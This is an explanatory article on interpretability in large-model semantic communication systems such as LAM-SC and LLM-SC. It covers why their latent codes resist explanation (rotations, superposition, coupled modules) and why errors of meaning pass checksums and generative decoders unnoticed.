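# Interpretability of large-model semantic encoders and the detection of bias and error in communication systems

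## What is a semantic encoder, and what does a large model add to it?

Semantic communication aims to deliver the meaning of a message, or the result of a task that depends on it, instead of an exact copy of every bit. A model at the sender, called the semantic encoder, turns a text, image or sound into a compact representation of its content. A semantic decoder at the receiver uses that representation to rebuild the content or produce the task result. In recent years, engineers have increasingly proposed large pretrained models for both jobs. These include language models, vision models and models that handle several kinds of data, and they have millions to billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

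Large models are hard to interpret. An engineer may see that an encoder kept the dog in a picture and dropped its leash without knowing why. This opacity may hide semantic errors and biases. A semantic error is a difference in meaning between what the sender sent and what the receiver rebuilt, even if every bit arrived intact. A bias is a systematic difference in how well content about, or from, different groups survives transmission. Engineers usually propose to address these faults through interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can understand and predict what a model does.

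### From symbols to meaning

Communication engineering deliberately left meaning out. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory concerns how accurately a receiver can reproduce the symbols a sender chose. Warren Weaver added two higher-level problems: how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and how effectively the received meaning influences what people do. According to *Semantic Communications for 6G* (Zhang, 2026), a survey written as coursework, engineers left both problems alone for seventy years, largely because nobody could measure meaning. As an example of what they missed, Zhang describes a surveillance camera whose job is to report that a pedestrian is crossing. The exact pixel data hardly matter for that job.

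*AGI-Driven Generative Semantic Communications* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the sender's phrase "the cat is on the mat" may arrive as "the feline is on the rug". This would be a failure in a conventional system but may be a success in a semantic one. However, "feline" also covers lions, and a rug is not quite a mat. In a learned system, a trained model determines whether these differences matter.

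### The transmission chain

*Large AI Model-Based Semantic Communications* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a semantic encoder extracts features from the source. A channel encoder converts those features into a signal that can withstand noise, and the signal crosses the physical channel, usually a radio link. At the receiver, a channel decoder recovers the features and a semantic decoder rebuilds the content from them.

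Alongside this chain, the system has a knowledge base, which is the background knowledge that sender and receiver share. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a housecat and a mouse, which a viewer with the right background recognises as Tom and Jerry. When both ends have that background, the sender can leave out a great deal. If their knowledge differs, they can interpret the same features differently, which may cause a semantic error even when the link works perfectly.

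Conventional digital systems code in two stages. Source coding removes redundancy from the content, and channel coding adds a controlled amount back so that the receiver can correct errors. This correction works until the noise passes a threshold and then fails abruptly, which engineers call the cliff effect. Joint source-channel coding uses one pair of neural networks for both stages. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic to Token Communication*, describe it in three steps. The encoder maps the source x to channel symbols, z = f(x). The channel delivers ẑ = Hz + n, where H is the channel's gain and n is noise. The decoder outputs the reconstruction x̂ = g(ẑ). Training adjusts f and g together to minimize the average distortion d(x, x̂), with a simulated channel as a fixed layer between them. Because training includes noise, quality declines gradually as the channel worsens.

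The choice of d strongly affects what the encoder preserves. If d measures pixel error, the encoder learns to preserve pixels. *Semantic Communications* (2026) explains that a designer can instead train the encoder to preserve the features that a classifier needs. The encoder may then discard whatever the classifier ignores. The same overview warns that such a system may perform poorly when the data or the channel differ substantially from those in training.

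Networks like these learn one kind of source for one kind of link. A large model has already completed its general training, a change that Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications*, sum up as "pre-train once, and then adapt many times". Its parameters can also serve as the communication system's knowledge base. Jiang and colleagues note that older word-embedding models may give the word "apple" the same features in "Apple Inc." and "apple soda", while a large model represents the two differently.

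Xie, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Intelligent Communications*, distinguish discriminative models, which extract a concise account from complex input, from generative models, which turn a concise account back into detailed data. Yuan and colleagues build a system on this distinction. Their sender uses a large model because it can serve many purposes without retraining, including some that nobody foresaw. For object recognition, it might transmit only class labels and a depth map, and the generative model at the receiver would add plausible colours and textures that were not in the transmission.

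Very little data may then need to cross the link. Ma and colleagues cite work that compressed images of 1024 by 1024 pixels to 0.0001 bits per pixel. That is about 105 bits for the whole image, roughly the size of thirteen typed characters, so nearly everything a viewer sees at the other end must come from the model.

### One image through LAM-SC

LAM-SC, an image system that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a useful example because its stages are separate enough to follow one by one. The system first passes an image to the Segment Anything Model, a large vision model from Meta AI that can outline objects in images it was not trained on. The model divides the image into segments, each meant to contain a single object.

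An attention network then scores the segments. It treats each segment as a channel, one layer in a stack, and summarises it by its maximum and average values. A small network turns these summaries into a weight for the segment. A further stage does the same across positions in the picture, since an object's place can matter as well as its identity, and outputs a selection. The system merges the selected segments into a new picture, which Jiang and colleagues call the semantic-aware image, and does not pass on the rest of the original. A user can also pick segments by hand.

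The semantic encoder, a small convolutional network, converts the reduced picture into features. A mask network takes those features and outputs a matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying the features by this matrix zeroes out those the mask network rates unimportant. The remaining features go through the channel encoder and over the simulated link. At the receiver, the decoders rebuild a picture, and the Segment Anything Model can run again to identify the objects in it.

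At five points in this sequence a trained model settles some part of what counts as the picture's meaning:

| Stage | What the model settles | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything Model | Where one object ends and the next begins | More than a billion outlines on 11 million images |
| Attention network | Which objects are worth sending | Recorded choices by people who selected segments |
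| Semantic encoder | Which features stand for those objects | The difference between original and recovered images |
| Mask network | Which features the link can do without | The difference between the rebuilt image and the semantic-aware one |
| Semantic decoder | What the picture looks like on arrival | The difference between original and recovered images |

The large model is responsible for only the first of these rows. A much smaller attention network decides which whole objects to remove, imitating the preferences of whoever made the recorded choices. The mask network's training loss is measured against the semantic-aware image, which no longer contains the unselected objects, so a pedestrian discarded by the attention network adds nothing to the loss.

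Jiang and colleagues illustrate the saving with one picture, which takes 49,152 bits in its original form. Ordinary semantic coding, without segmentation or masking, sends 21,632 bits, and LAM-SC sends 8,960, or 41% as much. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary system encoded the whole picture and LAM-SC encoded only the selected part. When Jiang and colleagues gave both systems the same semantic-aware images and matched them for structural similarity (a standard score of how closely two images agree), LAM-SC sent 55% as much data as the ordinary system. This smaller saving is the fair measure of the mask's effect. The additional saving in the first comparison comes with an input that omits part of the original picture.

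The same caution applies to the quality results. LAM-SC had the lowest loss and the highest structural similarity in the simulations, but the other systems transmitted full images, so the scores cannot show whether the attention network kept the right objects.

### Language models and tokens

Text needs no segmentation, and a large model can play a different part in sending it. *Large Language Model Enabled Semantic Communication Systems* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM-SC, a system that uses two things every language model already has. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the discrete units (whole words or fragments) that the model reads and writes, serves as the semantic encoder. What the model learned in pretraining about how probable each token is after the ones before it serves as the knowledge base.

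The tokenizer discards nothing, since the receiver can turn the tokens back into the exact original text. It does compress. The test passages averaged 349 characters, or about 2,790 bits at eight bits each, and became 79 tokens, or about 1,180 bits at fifteen bits each. The judgement about meaning comes at the receiver, which must guess the tokens from a noisy signal. For each candidate token it computes a score:

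score = N₀ · ln P(token | preceding tokens) − (distance between the received signal and the token's own signal)²

Here N₀ is the strength of the noise and P is the language model's probability. The receiver looks for the sequence with the highest total. Checking every possible sequence would take too long, so it keeps only the best few candidates at each step, which is called beam search.

Suppose two tokens fit the context and the language model assigns one of them 100 times the probability of the other. With N₀ at 0.1, the received signal must be closer to the less likely token by about 0.46 in squared distance for that token to be chosen. With N₀ at 0.5, the margin rises to 2.3, so a noisier link makes the outcome depend more on the language model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues accept that the system favours sentences with a high real-world probability and cannot transmit one with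 zero probability, arguing that impossible sentences convey no meaningful information. This argument overlooks improbable content that does carry information, such as an unfamiliar surname or a piece of surprising news, which is often the whole point of the message.

Wang and colleagues simulated LLM-SC with Vicuna, an open language model of seven billion parameters, on proceedings of the European Parliament, and compared it with DeepSC, an earlier system with jointly trained networks. DeepSC did better when the signal was less than about twice as strong as the noise (3 decibels). Above that level LLM-SC recovered more of the text, and beyond ten times the noise (10 decibels) it made almost no errors. DeepSC did not reach that accuracy at any signal strength. Parliamentary English is similar to much of the text language models are trained on, so these results are weak evidence of how well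 the system would handle dialect or rare names.

Token communication extends the idea to other media. Ma and colleagues present it as the successor to semantic communication, which they argue lacks a standard unit. Each semantic system has its own representation, tied to one model and one kind of data, whereas recent large models already read text, images, audio and robot actions as tokens. For an image, an encoder computes a list of numbers for each part of the picture and replaces each list with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The link still carries bits, and with a codebook of 1,024 entries, each token takes ten bits. The index is an arbitrary label, so neighbouring indices need not represent similar content. Some designs instead send the lists themselves, known as continuous tokens, as an analogue signal.

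With a large model, the system can allot protection and handle errors at the level of tokens. A sender can rank tokens by their importance to the task or by how easily the receiver could predict them. These rankings can disagree, because a word may be central to a sentence and still be obvious from its neighbours. Ada-TokenCom, one design that Ma and colleagues review, transmits only the beginning of an image's token sequence, and an identical model at the receiver generates the rest. In another simulation, with 256 tokens per image, a receiver that filled in doubtful tokens from context cut the share of wrong tokens from 15% to 3% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels.

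### Simulation and deployment

Most of this work, including LAM-SC and LLM-SC, has been tested only in simulation. Wang and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of feasibility, not an extensive benchmark. According to Zhang, testbeds remain rare across the field.

One exception is *DeepStream* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2025), a joint source-channel coding system that sent images and video in real time over software-defined radios. Feeding the encoder's output straight into a standard radio format gave much worse picture quality than the simulated ideal. Neighbouring values in the output resembled each other, while the format is designed for independent values, and occasional extreme values distorted the signal in the amplifier. With a redesigned interface, the system produced good images at 10 decibels, where the standard scheme recovered nothing meaningful. However, DeepStream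 uses networks trained for the link, and it does not show whether a system with billions of parameters could meet the same deadlines.

Standards are also at an early stage. 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, approved its first study of 6G radio access in June 2026 and agreed a timeline for the first 6G specifications, as Microwave Journal reported. A draft status report from 3GPP gives March 2027 as the target for finishing the broader study of 6G radio. Binding specifications are expected only in the release after the current one, according to 6GWorld's *3GPP in Fukuoka*. In a contribution to 3GPP, one company proposes that 99.9% of text tokens should arrive, but that 80 to 99% may be enough for other kinds, according to figures reproduced by Ma and colleagues. Data centres already move large quantities of tokens between machines, because the biggest models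 run on many processors at once.

### The 2023 warning

Jiang and colleagues wrote, among the open issues at the end of the LAM-SC paper, that large models often lack interpretability, which "can pose difficulties in identifying potential biases or errors". They named two tools from explainable AI as a possible remedy: fuzzy rules, which are if-then statements with graded conditions, and heat maps, which colour the parts of an input that influenced the output most.

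The four-sentence passage does not report whether anyone found bias or error in LAM-SC, and the paper tests neither tool. The passage is only a reasonable conjecture by people who had just built such a system. In 2026, Ma and colleagues raised a similar concern that pretrained models may inherit biases from their training data, and called for debiasing, adversarial training and interpretability analysis. They added that these remedies depend on somebody being able to detect the failures. Existing benchmarks measure bias and invented content offline, whereas a receiver would have to flag problems in its own reconstruction while generating it.

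"Identifying" a fault can mean noticing it, locating it or explaining it, and these tasks need different evidence. Suppose that LAM-SC transmits a street scene and a cyclist is missing from the received picture. Anyone who compares the two pictures can notice the error without knowing anything about the models. To notice a bias, an engineer would compare many transmissions and check whether, for example, wheelchair users disappear more often than other pedestrians. That takes more data, but it doesn't require looking inside the encoder either.

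An engineer can fairly easily find the stage where LAM-SC lost the cyclist because, unlike a single jointly trained network, it has separate stages to inspect. The engineer can check whether the Segment Anything Model outlined the cyclist, whether the attention network selected that segment, and whether the cyclist reappears with the mask switched off.

Explaining the error means saying why the stage at fault behaved as it did. If it was the attention network, perhaps the people whose choices were recorded as training data seldom picked cyclists, or perhaps the network had learned to select large segments over small ones, whatever they showed. The first problem calls for new training examples, and the second may call for a different network. To tell which is more likely, an engineer needs evidence of what information the network used.

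## Why are the encoder's decisions hard to explain?

The obvious way to find out what information an encoder used is to look at its latent vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs. An engineer who runs the encoder can print them all, but they are hard to interpret for several reasons. Some of these reasons apply even to an encoder that outputs only two numbers, while others arise mainly when the system includes a large model.

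### Training does not fix the coordinates

Suppose an encoder describes street scenes with two numbers, z = (z₁, z₂). The first is 1 if the scene contains a cyclist and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 at night and 0 by day. Anyone could learn to read this code. Now suppose the encoder outputs Az instead, where A is a matrix that rotates every vector by 45 degrees:

A = (1/√2) × [1 −1; 1 1], so that (z₁, z₂) becomes ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2)

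| Scene | Readable code z | Rotated code Az |
|---|---|---|
| Empty street by day | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cyclist by day | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Empty street at night | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Cyclist at night | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

In the rotated code, the first number is 0 both for an empty street by day and for a cyclist at night. The second is 0.71 both for a cyclist by day and for an empty street at night. Neither number alone shows whether there is a cyclist. But if the decoder first rotates the vector back, the receiver gets exactly the same picture as before.

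The same holds for any encoder f and decoder g. Replacing f(x) with A·f(x) and g(z) with g(A⁻¹z) gives g(A⁻¹A·f(x)) = g(f(x)), so the reconstructions and the training loss stay the same. Real networks can easily learn such a code, because encoders often end and decoders often begin with multiplication by a learned matrix, and these matrices can absorb A and A⁻¹.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) works through this argument for linear autoencoders, which are encoder-decoder pairs that use only matrix multiplication and learn to reproduce their input. The rotation destroys no information. Any weighted sum of the original numbers can also be written as a weighted sum of the rotated ones, so a test that uses the whole vector can still detect the cyclist. The paper adds that training does not necessarily scramble the coordinates, but good reconstruction is no evidence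 of whether it has.

A flexible enough decoder allows many changes to the latent vectors besides rotations. *Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) shows that a standard autoencoder can apply any invertible remapping to them, which leaves the encoder "essentially unconstrained".

Channel noise rules out some of these codes. White Gaussian noise adds an independent random error of the same typical size to every number. If the encoder made one number ten times smaller, the decoder would have to multiply it by ten and would amplify the noise along with it. A rotation has no such cost. The receiver gets Az + n, and rotating back gives

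A⁻¹(Az + n) = z + A⁻¹n

When A is a rotation, A⁻¹n has the same distribution as n, because white Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. (A⁻¹ is then the transpose Aᵀ, so the noise covariance σ²I becomes Aᵀ(σ²I)A = σ²I.) The rotation also preserves the length of each vector, so the transmitter needs no extra power. Average distortion is therefore the same with or without the rotation, and training still does not favor the readable code.

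An uneven link breaks the symmetry. If one number travels over a strong subchannel and the other over a weak one, the loss is lower when the strong one carries the content whose errors would raise the loss most. The coordinates then depend on how much errors affect the loss, so each number may still mix information about cyclists and darkness.

Some designs fix the coordinates in other ways. A linear variational autoencoder adds noise to each latent number during training, and the amount can be adjusted separately for each number. According to *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019), such a model recovers the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) instead removes the leftover rotation after training, by searching for statistically independent coordinates. Its argument covers models such as the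 last layers of GPT-class language models. Neither kind of coordinate has to match a human concept, though. If cyclists are rarer at night, "cyclist" and "night" are not independent, so a method that looks for independent coordinates won't necessarily find those two.

### More concepts than dimensions

An engineer who finds the right rotation can recover the readable code above because its two concepts still have perpendicular directions. This stops working when a model stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this superposition. In its formal definition, the concepts' directions overlap, but a single decoder can still recover each concept's value to within a set tolerance.

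The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two dimensions. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, with "cyclist" pointing to 12 o'clock, "snow" to 4 and "shop sign" to 8. The encoder adds the arrows for the concepts in the scene and sends the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the sum. For each concept, the decoder measures how far that point lies along the concept's arrow and replaces any negative value with zero.

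| Scene contains | Vector sent | Recovered: cyclist, snow, sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Snow | (0.87, −0.5) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Shop sign | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cyclist and snow | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The vertical number rises for a cyclist and falls for snow or a shop sign. The horizontal number rises for snow and falls for a sign. Each number therefore responds to several unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. Rotating the axes cannot give each of the three concepts its own number, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions.

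Training can favour this arrangement because most concepts are absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts that must share a single number, each appearing independently in 1% of scenes. If the encoder stores one concept and ignores the other, it makes an error in 1% of scenes. If it instead stores one as +1 and the other as −1, the decoder fails only when both are present and cancel out. This happens in 0.01% of scenes and gets both concepts wrong, so the total error is 0.02%, a fiftieth of the error from ignoring one concept. More generally, if each concept appears with probability p, ignoring one gives an error of p and sharing gives 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is less than half.

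The remaining errors occur with combinations of objects. In the table, a snowy street with both a cyclist and a shop sign produces the same vector as an empty snowy street, so no decoder of any size can tell them apart. Tests that use one object at a time would never reveal this.

Superposition can also mislead an engineer who tests whether the vector still contains a concept. In the one-number example, the best linear test, which can only scale and shift the number, leaves half of each concept's variance unexplained, however rare the concepts are. When the concepts are rare, the nonlinear decoder recovers almost all of that variance. An engineer who relied on the linear test might conclude that the encoder had dropped the cyclist when the fault was at the receiver.

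It is less clear how much superposition contributes to the mixed neurons in real models, because a plain rotation produces them too. Shi and colleagues also describe models that had enough room for every concept but still mixed several in one neuron. Random starting values put the concepts there, and noise during training helped keep them there. The same might happen in semantic encoders, which often train with simulated channel noise, although the experiments did not involve communication systems. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

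Some evidence also suggests that the problem is less severe than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computation about as sparsely with individual neurons from certain layers as with the features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate mixed concepts. In those layers, each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so a rotation would change the result and the symmetry argument does not hold. The finding may not apply to the vector that a semantic encoder transmits, because that vector often comes straight out of a matrix multiplication.

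### The decision is spread over several modules

Even if an engineer could read every vector, they might not find where the system "decided" to drop something. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) describes the semantic encoder, the semantic decoder and their shared knowledge base as "tightly coupled". When these parts train together, the loss measures only their combined result, and each part adapts to the others' quirks.

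Suppose the encoder passes on a cyclist's feature at 80% of its original strength, and a power controller then transmits it at 80% of the usual amplitude. The feature arrives at 64%, but the decoder draws a cyclist only at 70% or more, so it leaves the cyclist out. Restoring either the encoder or the power controller to full strength would bring the cyclist back, and so would lowering the decoder's threshold to 60%. An engineer who changes one module at a time would therefore find that each of the three was responsible.

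LAM-SC's separate stages make it easier to find where an object was lost, but in other designs the sender's decisions depend more closely on the receiver. In *Semantic Communications using Foundation Models*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2023) built a text system in which the language model GPT-3.5 repairs sentences at the receiver. In one version, a classifier at the sender rates the importance of each feature in a sentence. To train it, they disrupted one feature at a time and had GPT-3.5 try to repair the sentence. If the repair worked, they labelled the feature unimportant. The sender transmits important features on good subchannels and the rest on bad ones.

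How well this system protects a word therefore depends on what a language model at the receiving end could infer during training. If an unusual surname arrives as a common one, the semantic encoder may have represented the name poorly, the classifier may have sent it over a bad subchannel, the semantic decoder may have garbled it, or GPT-3.5 may have "corrected" it. Several of these may have happened at once, and a full explanation would have to cover how they interacted.

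### Meaning depends on the receiver's model

A transmitted vector has no meaning apart from the model that decodes it. Suppose one manufacturer's sender uses the rotated code, and another manufacturer's receiver expects the readable one. The sender transmits a cyclist at night as (0, 1.41). The receiver decodes the first number as "no cyclist" and the second as "very dark". It misses the cyclist even though the link introduced no errors and each device works correctly with equipment from its own manufacturer.

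*Latent Space Alignment for AI-Native MIMO Semantic Communications* (2025) classifies such misalignment as a type of semantic noise. According to *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2025), the misalignment typically appears when the two ends were not trained jointly. Retraining one end could also cause it, even if the new version scores better in its own tests.

The usual remedy is an equalizer, which converts the sender's vectors into ones the receiver can decode correctly. *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) fits one by comparing the converted vectors with the intended ones on a set of examples called "semantic pilots". In the two-number code without noise, two examples are enough. Knowing that (0.71, 0.71) should become (1, 0) and that (−0.71, 0.71) should become (0, 1) is sufficient to solve for the rotation.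 Real latent vectors are much longer, and the relation between two models may not be a simple rotation.

*Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) points out that decoders tolerate some alignment error without doing worse at their task. This tolerance makes the system easier to operate but harder to explain, because it can pass a test of its main task even if the two models still represent content outside that task differently. The equalizer is also one more learned module that could have caused an error.

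The shared tokens that Ma and colleagues advocate would remove part of the problem, because a common codebook would ensure that both ends look up the same entry for each index. The models at each end could still interpret the same sequence differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Large AI Models for Future Communications* (2025) lists semantic standardization as an open problem, especially for systems with many users and several kinds of data.

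Jiang, Wen and colleagues note that a system with a generative decoder can produce different content from the same transmission. Even a fixed encoder and decoder may therefore not determine the message, so an explanation of the received picture has to include the random choices made while generating it.

### Closed data and closed weights

An operator that trains its own small encoder has the training examples and the weights (the learned parameters). If the encoder keeps leaving out cyclists, the operator can count the cyclists in the data, add more and train again. An operator that uses another company's large model can usually do much less.

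In the text system, for example, Jiang, Wen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 through a prompt that began "Fix the errors in this sentence". In two more elaborate versions, they also gave it a summary of the topic with examples of faulty and corrected sentences, or changed what the sender protected. All of these changes happen outside the model. An operator with only this kind of access can test how the output varies with the input, but cannot inspect latent vectors or calculate how strongly each internal value affected the result.

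Downloadable weights make those calculations possible, but they do not show what the model learned from, and many developers release them without the pretraining data. Without that data, an engineer could establish that a model replaces rare surnames with common ones, and perhaps find the neurons involved, but could not check how often those surnames appeared in training. Publishing the data would help, but nobody can read billions of examples, so an engineer would still need a good guess about what to search for.

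### What grows with scale

Arbitrary coordinates are as much a problem for small encoders as for large ones, though the range of equivalent codes grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A rotation in two dimensions has one adjustable angle, while a rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500 for a vector of 1,000 numbers. Dependence on the receiver also predates large models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* that semantic models in general are usually built for one task and one pair of devices. This dependence matters more with a large generative decoder because the decoder supplies more of what the user sees.

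Superposition occurs in networks with only two latent numbers. Scale has a mixed effect on it, because a wider model has more room for concepts but may also learn more of them. Shi and colleagues report a theory that overlap between concepts makes a model's loss fall in proportion to 1/width. Researchers who compared open language models of different sizes found that loss fell as width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This is consistent with overlap that shrinks in wider models without disappearing. However, the researchers looked for overlap only in the final layer, and a matching exponent doesn't prove that overlap is the cause.

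Adding large models to an existing chain as segmenters, classifiers or repairers, as in LAM-SC and the GPT-3.5 system, worsens the problem of scattered decisions. A single large model that replaced several modules could leave fewer places to look, but each would be harder to inspect. Closed data and weights are the cause most specific to large models, since few network operators could afford to pretrain their own. Jiang, Wen and colleagues warn that explaining such models may be "an insurmountable task", but they give no argument for this. The causes above do not establish it either, since several have partial remedies and closed weights are a commercial choice.

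### What communication engineers mean by "interpretable"

Surveys of semantic communication have called for more interpretable systems since at least 2022, but they do not agree on what interpretability means. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's decisions. The paper uses "explainable AI" only for the study of a network's hidden states. Its example uses gradients, which measure how much the decoder's output would change if a feature changed slightly. A sender could use these to give the most influential features more power.

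Jiang and colleagues, who designed LAM-SC, put their 2023 warning under the heading "Explainability and Transparency" but wrote about interpretability, without distinguishing the three terms. *Task-oriented Explainable Semantic Communications* (Ma, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) applies "explainable" to the transmitted features themselves, which its system separates into independent factors that a person can name. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Semantic Communications* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) aims for "theoretical interpretability", meaning that quantities from information theory, such as semantic entropy and semantic distortion, should account for how the system performs.

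Later surveys put more weight on oversight. Guo and colleagues want explainable AI to make the decisions of black-box encoders and decoders transparent and traceable. Zia, Ouameur and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on explainable AI for semantic communication*, aim for systems that are "more interpretable, auditable, and accountable". Auditing requires records of what a system did, and accountability requires someone to answer for it, so both could be achieved without anyone understanding the network.

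The confusion extends beyond communications, as *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of other surveys, found no agreement across AI research on what either term means. It proposed defining explainability as providing insights that meet an audience's need, and interpretability as how far those insights make sense given what the audience already knows. By these definitions, a heat map could be interpretable to a radio engineer but useless to the person whose picture arrived with a cyclist missing. Yang and colleagues' definition instead concerns predicting the model's behaviour and doesn't require an explanation.

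The same system can be interpretable under one of these definitions and uninterpretable under another. An encoder that always drops the smallest object in a picture is highly interpretable in Yang and colleagues' sense, because a person can predict its behaviour after a few examples. That would help people notice a fault, but they might still not know which component produces the rule or why the encoder learned it. A system with named features might transmit "hair colour: brown" for a person with red hair, and the label would show the error but not its cause. If Wu and colleagues' measures put a firm limit on average semantic distortion, an engineer would know how much meaning the system loses overall but not why one particular cyclist disappeared.

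## Why do errors of meaning pass unnoticed?

Someone has to notice that an encoder dropped a cyclist before anyone can explain why. Conventional links very reliably detect whether bits changed in transit, but they don't check whether those bits described the source correctly.

### What a checksum checks

A conventional transmitter calculates a short number, called a checksum, from each block of data and sends it with the block. The receiver repeats the calculation on the data that arrived and requests the block again if the two numbers differ. *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes the version used in mobile networks, hybrid automatic repeat request (HARQ), which adds an error-correcting code. The receiver repairs what damage it can and requests another transmission only if the checksum still fails.

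The usual checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), the remainder from a division carried out on the bits. Ordinary arithmetic shows the principle. Suppose a hospital system encodes each medication order as five digits. The first is 1 for "give" or 2 for "withhold", the next two identify the drug, and the last two are the dose in milligrams. The sender divides this five-digit number by 97 and attaches the remainder to the order.

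A doctor writes "Do not give another 5 mg of morphine." If morphine is drug 17, the correct code is 21705. The semantic encoder misses the negation and outputs 11705. The sender divides this code by 97 and transmits it with the remainder, 65. On the first attempt, noise changes the dose from 05 to 85. The receiver divides 11785 by 97, gets a remainder of 48 and requests the message again. The second copy arrives intact and gives the expected remainder of 65, so the decoder writes "Give another 5 mg of morphine."

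The link caught the dose error caused by noise but delivered the encoder's wrong instruction. The sender calculated 65 from the encoder's output, so a match shows only that both ends have the same number. The correct code would have left a remainder of 74, but no device calculated it. A longer checksum would not help. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) puts the chance that a 32-bit CRC matches by accident at 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion, and lowering that chance would only make it more certain that the receiver had an exact copy of the encoder's mistake.

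The decoder's mistakes also go unnoticed, because they happen after the check. *Generative Semantic HARQ* (2026) notes that bit errors rarely get past the CRC and retransmission, but the decoder's latent vector can differ from the encoder's. Low-precision hardware may round its values, or an operator may have added noise to protect privacy.

A checksum can also reject a message whose meaning survived. In an example from *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022), "does not like" arrives as "dislikes". For this reason, *Joint Source-Channel-Check Coding with HARQ for Reliable Semantic Communications* (2026) calls bit-level checks "fundamentally mismatched" with semantic communication. Yue, Pang and colleagues point out in *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (2026) that joint source-channel coding has no independent check on what the decoder produces.

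Yue and colleagues would keep the standard code and its CRC, and add a second check in which a language model judges whether the decoded text is plausible. An error would then go undetected only if it passed the CRC and read naturally. This should catch a lot of garbled text, but an error that produces a natural sentence, such as "Give another 5 mg of morphine", could still pass. Yue and colleagues recognise that a negation or a number can invert a command, and they propose giving such words more protection against noise, but this doesn't help if the encoder has already dropped the negation.

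### How a generative decoder fills gaps

A generative decoder can make errors harder to notice by filling gaps so that the message looks complete. *ToDMA* (2025) gives the example of a caption that arrives as "A beach with palm [gap] and clear blue water". A language model fills in "trees", which is probably right. If the gap were the dose in a prescription, the same method would supply a common dose, and the sentence would be just as fluent if that dose were wrong.

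For images, the decoder is often a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step. *Generative AI Meets 6G and Beyond* (2025) describes its job as drawing a sample from the pictures that could have led to the received data ẑ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each picture x is

p(x | ẑ) ∝ p(ẑ | x) · p(x)

The two factors correspond to the two parts of LLM-SC's token score, which are fit to the received signal and probability according to the model. When two pictures fit equally well, only p(x) distinguishes them.

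Suppose a transmission indicates that a woman is carrying a bag but omits its colour, and 5% of similar bags in the training data were purple. A decoder that samples accurately will draw a purple bag 5% of the time. If her bag is purple, 95% of the reconstructions will show the wrong colour, but they will all look like ordinary photographs.

A decoder trained only to minimise squared pixel error does best by drawing the average of all the possible colours. The result tends to look dull or blurred, which gives the viewer some warning. Generative image codecs (programs that compress and rebuild pictures) add a perceptual term to the training loss, which rewards realistic detail. According to *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024), giving this term more weight leaves the model free to "make up" details.

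Yue and colleagues describe a partial safeguard for text, in which the receiver uses the language model to generate several possible repairs, re-encodes each one and keeps the one closest to the received signal. This rejects repairs that contradict the transmission, but it cannot recover anything the encoder discarded, because the signal contains no evidence about it.

### Miscompressions

Hofer and Böhme introduced the word "miscompression" for a discrepancy in meaning between an original image, or a detail of it, and the version rebuilt after neural compression. A discrepancy counts if a person asked to describe the relevant part in words would describe it differently in the two versions. They ran standard test images through five neural codecs and inspected the reconstructions of 552 images. They used no radio link, so channel noise cannot have caused any of the changes they found.

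In one picture, a codec called HiFiC turned the number 2264-7668 into 2254-7664. The digits were sharp, and Google's text-recognition software read the same wrong number. A conventional JPEG of the same size made the digits hard to read. The JPEG was the safer record, despite looking worse, because nobody would have relied on it.

Hofer and Böhme sort miscompressions by what happened to the image signal:

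| Category | What changed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Brightness, colour or the strength of fine detail | A car's brake lights go out; a working watch looks switched off; the cross on a church tower and the people in a park disappear |
| Geometry | Position, direction or outline | A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it; a person's profile changes direction; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
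| Shape | The contour of an object | An 8 on a camera lens becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights become round |

The scheme has a separate flag, "symbol", for changes to anything with a conventional meaning, such as digits, traffic signs or religious jewellery. The flag can apply in any category and marks the cases where a small change matters most. A leaf that looks like a crack is probably harmless, but a round green light usually means that drivers may go in any direction. The scheme doesn't assign changes to the encoder or the decoder, so it helps people notice and record errors but not locate or explain them.

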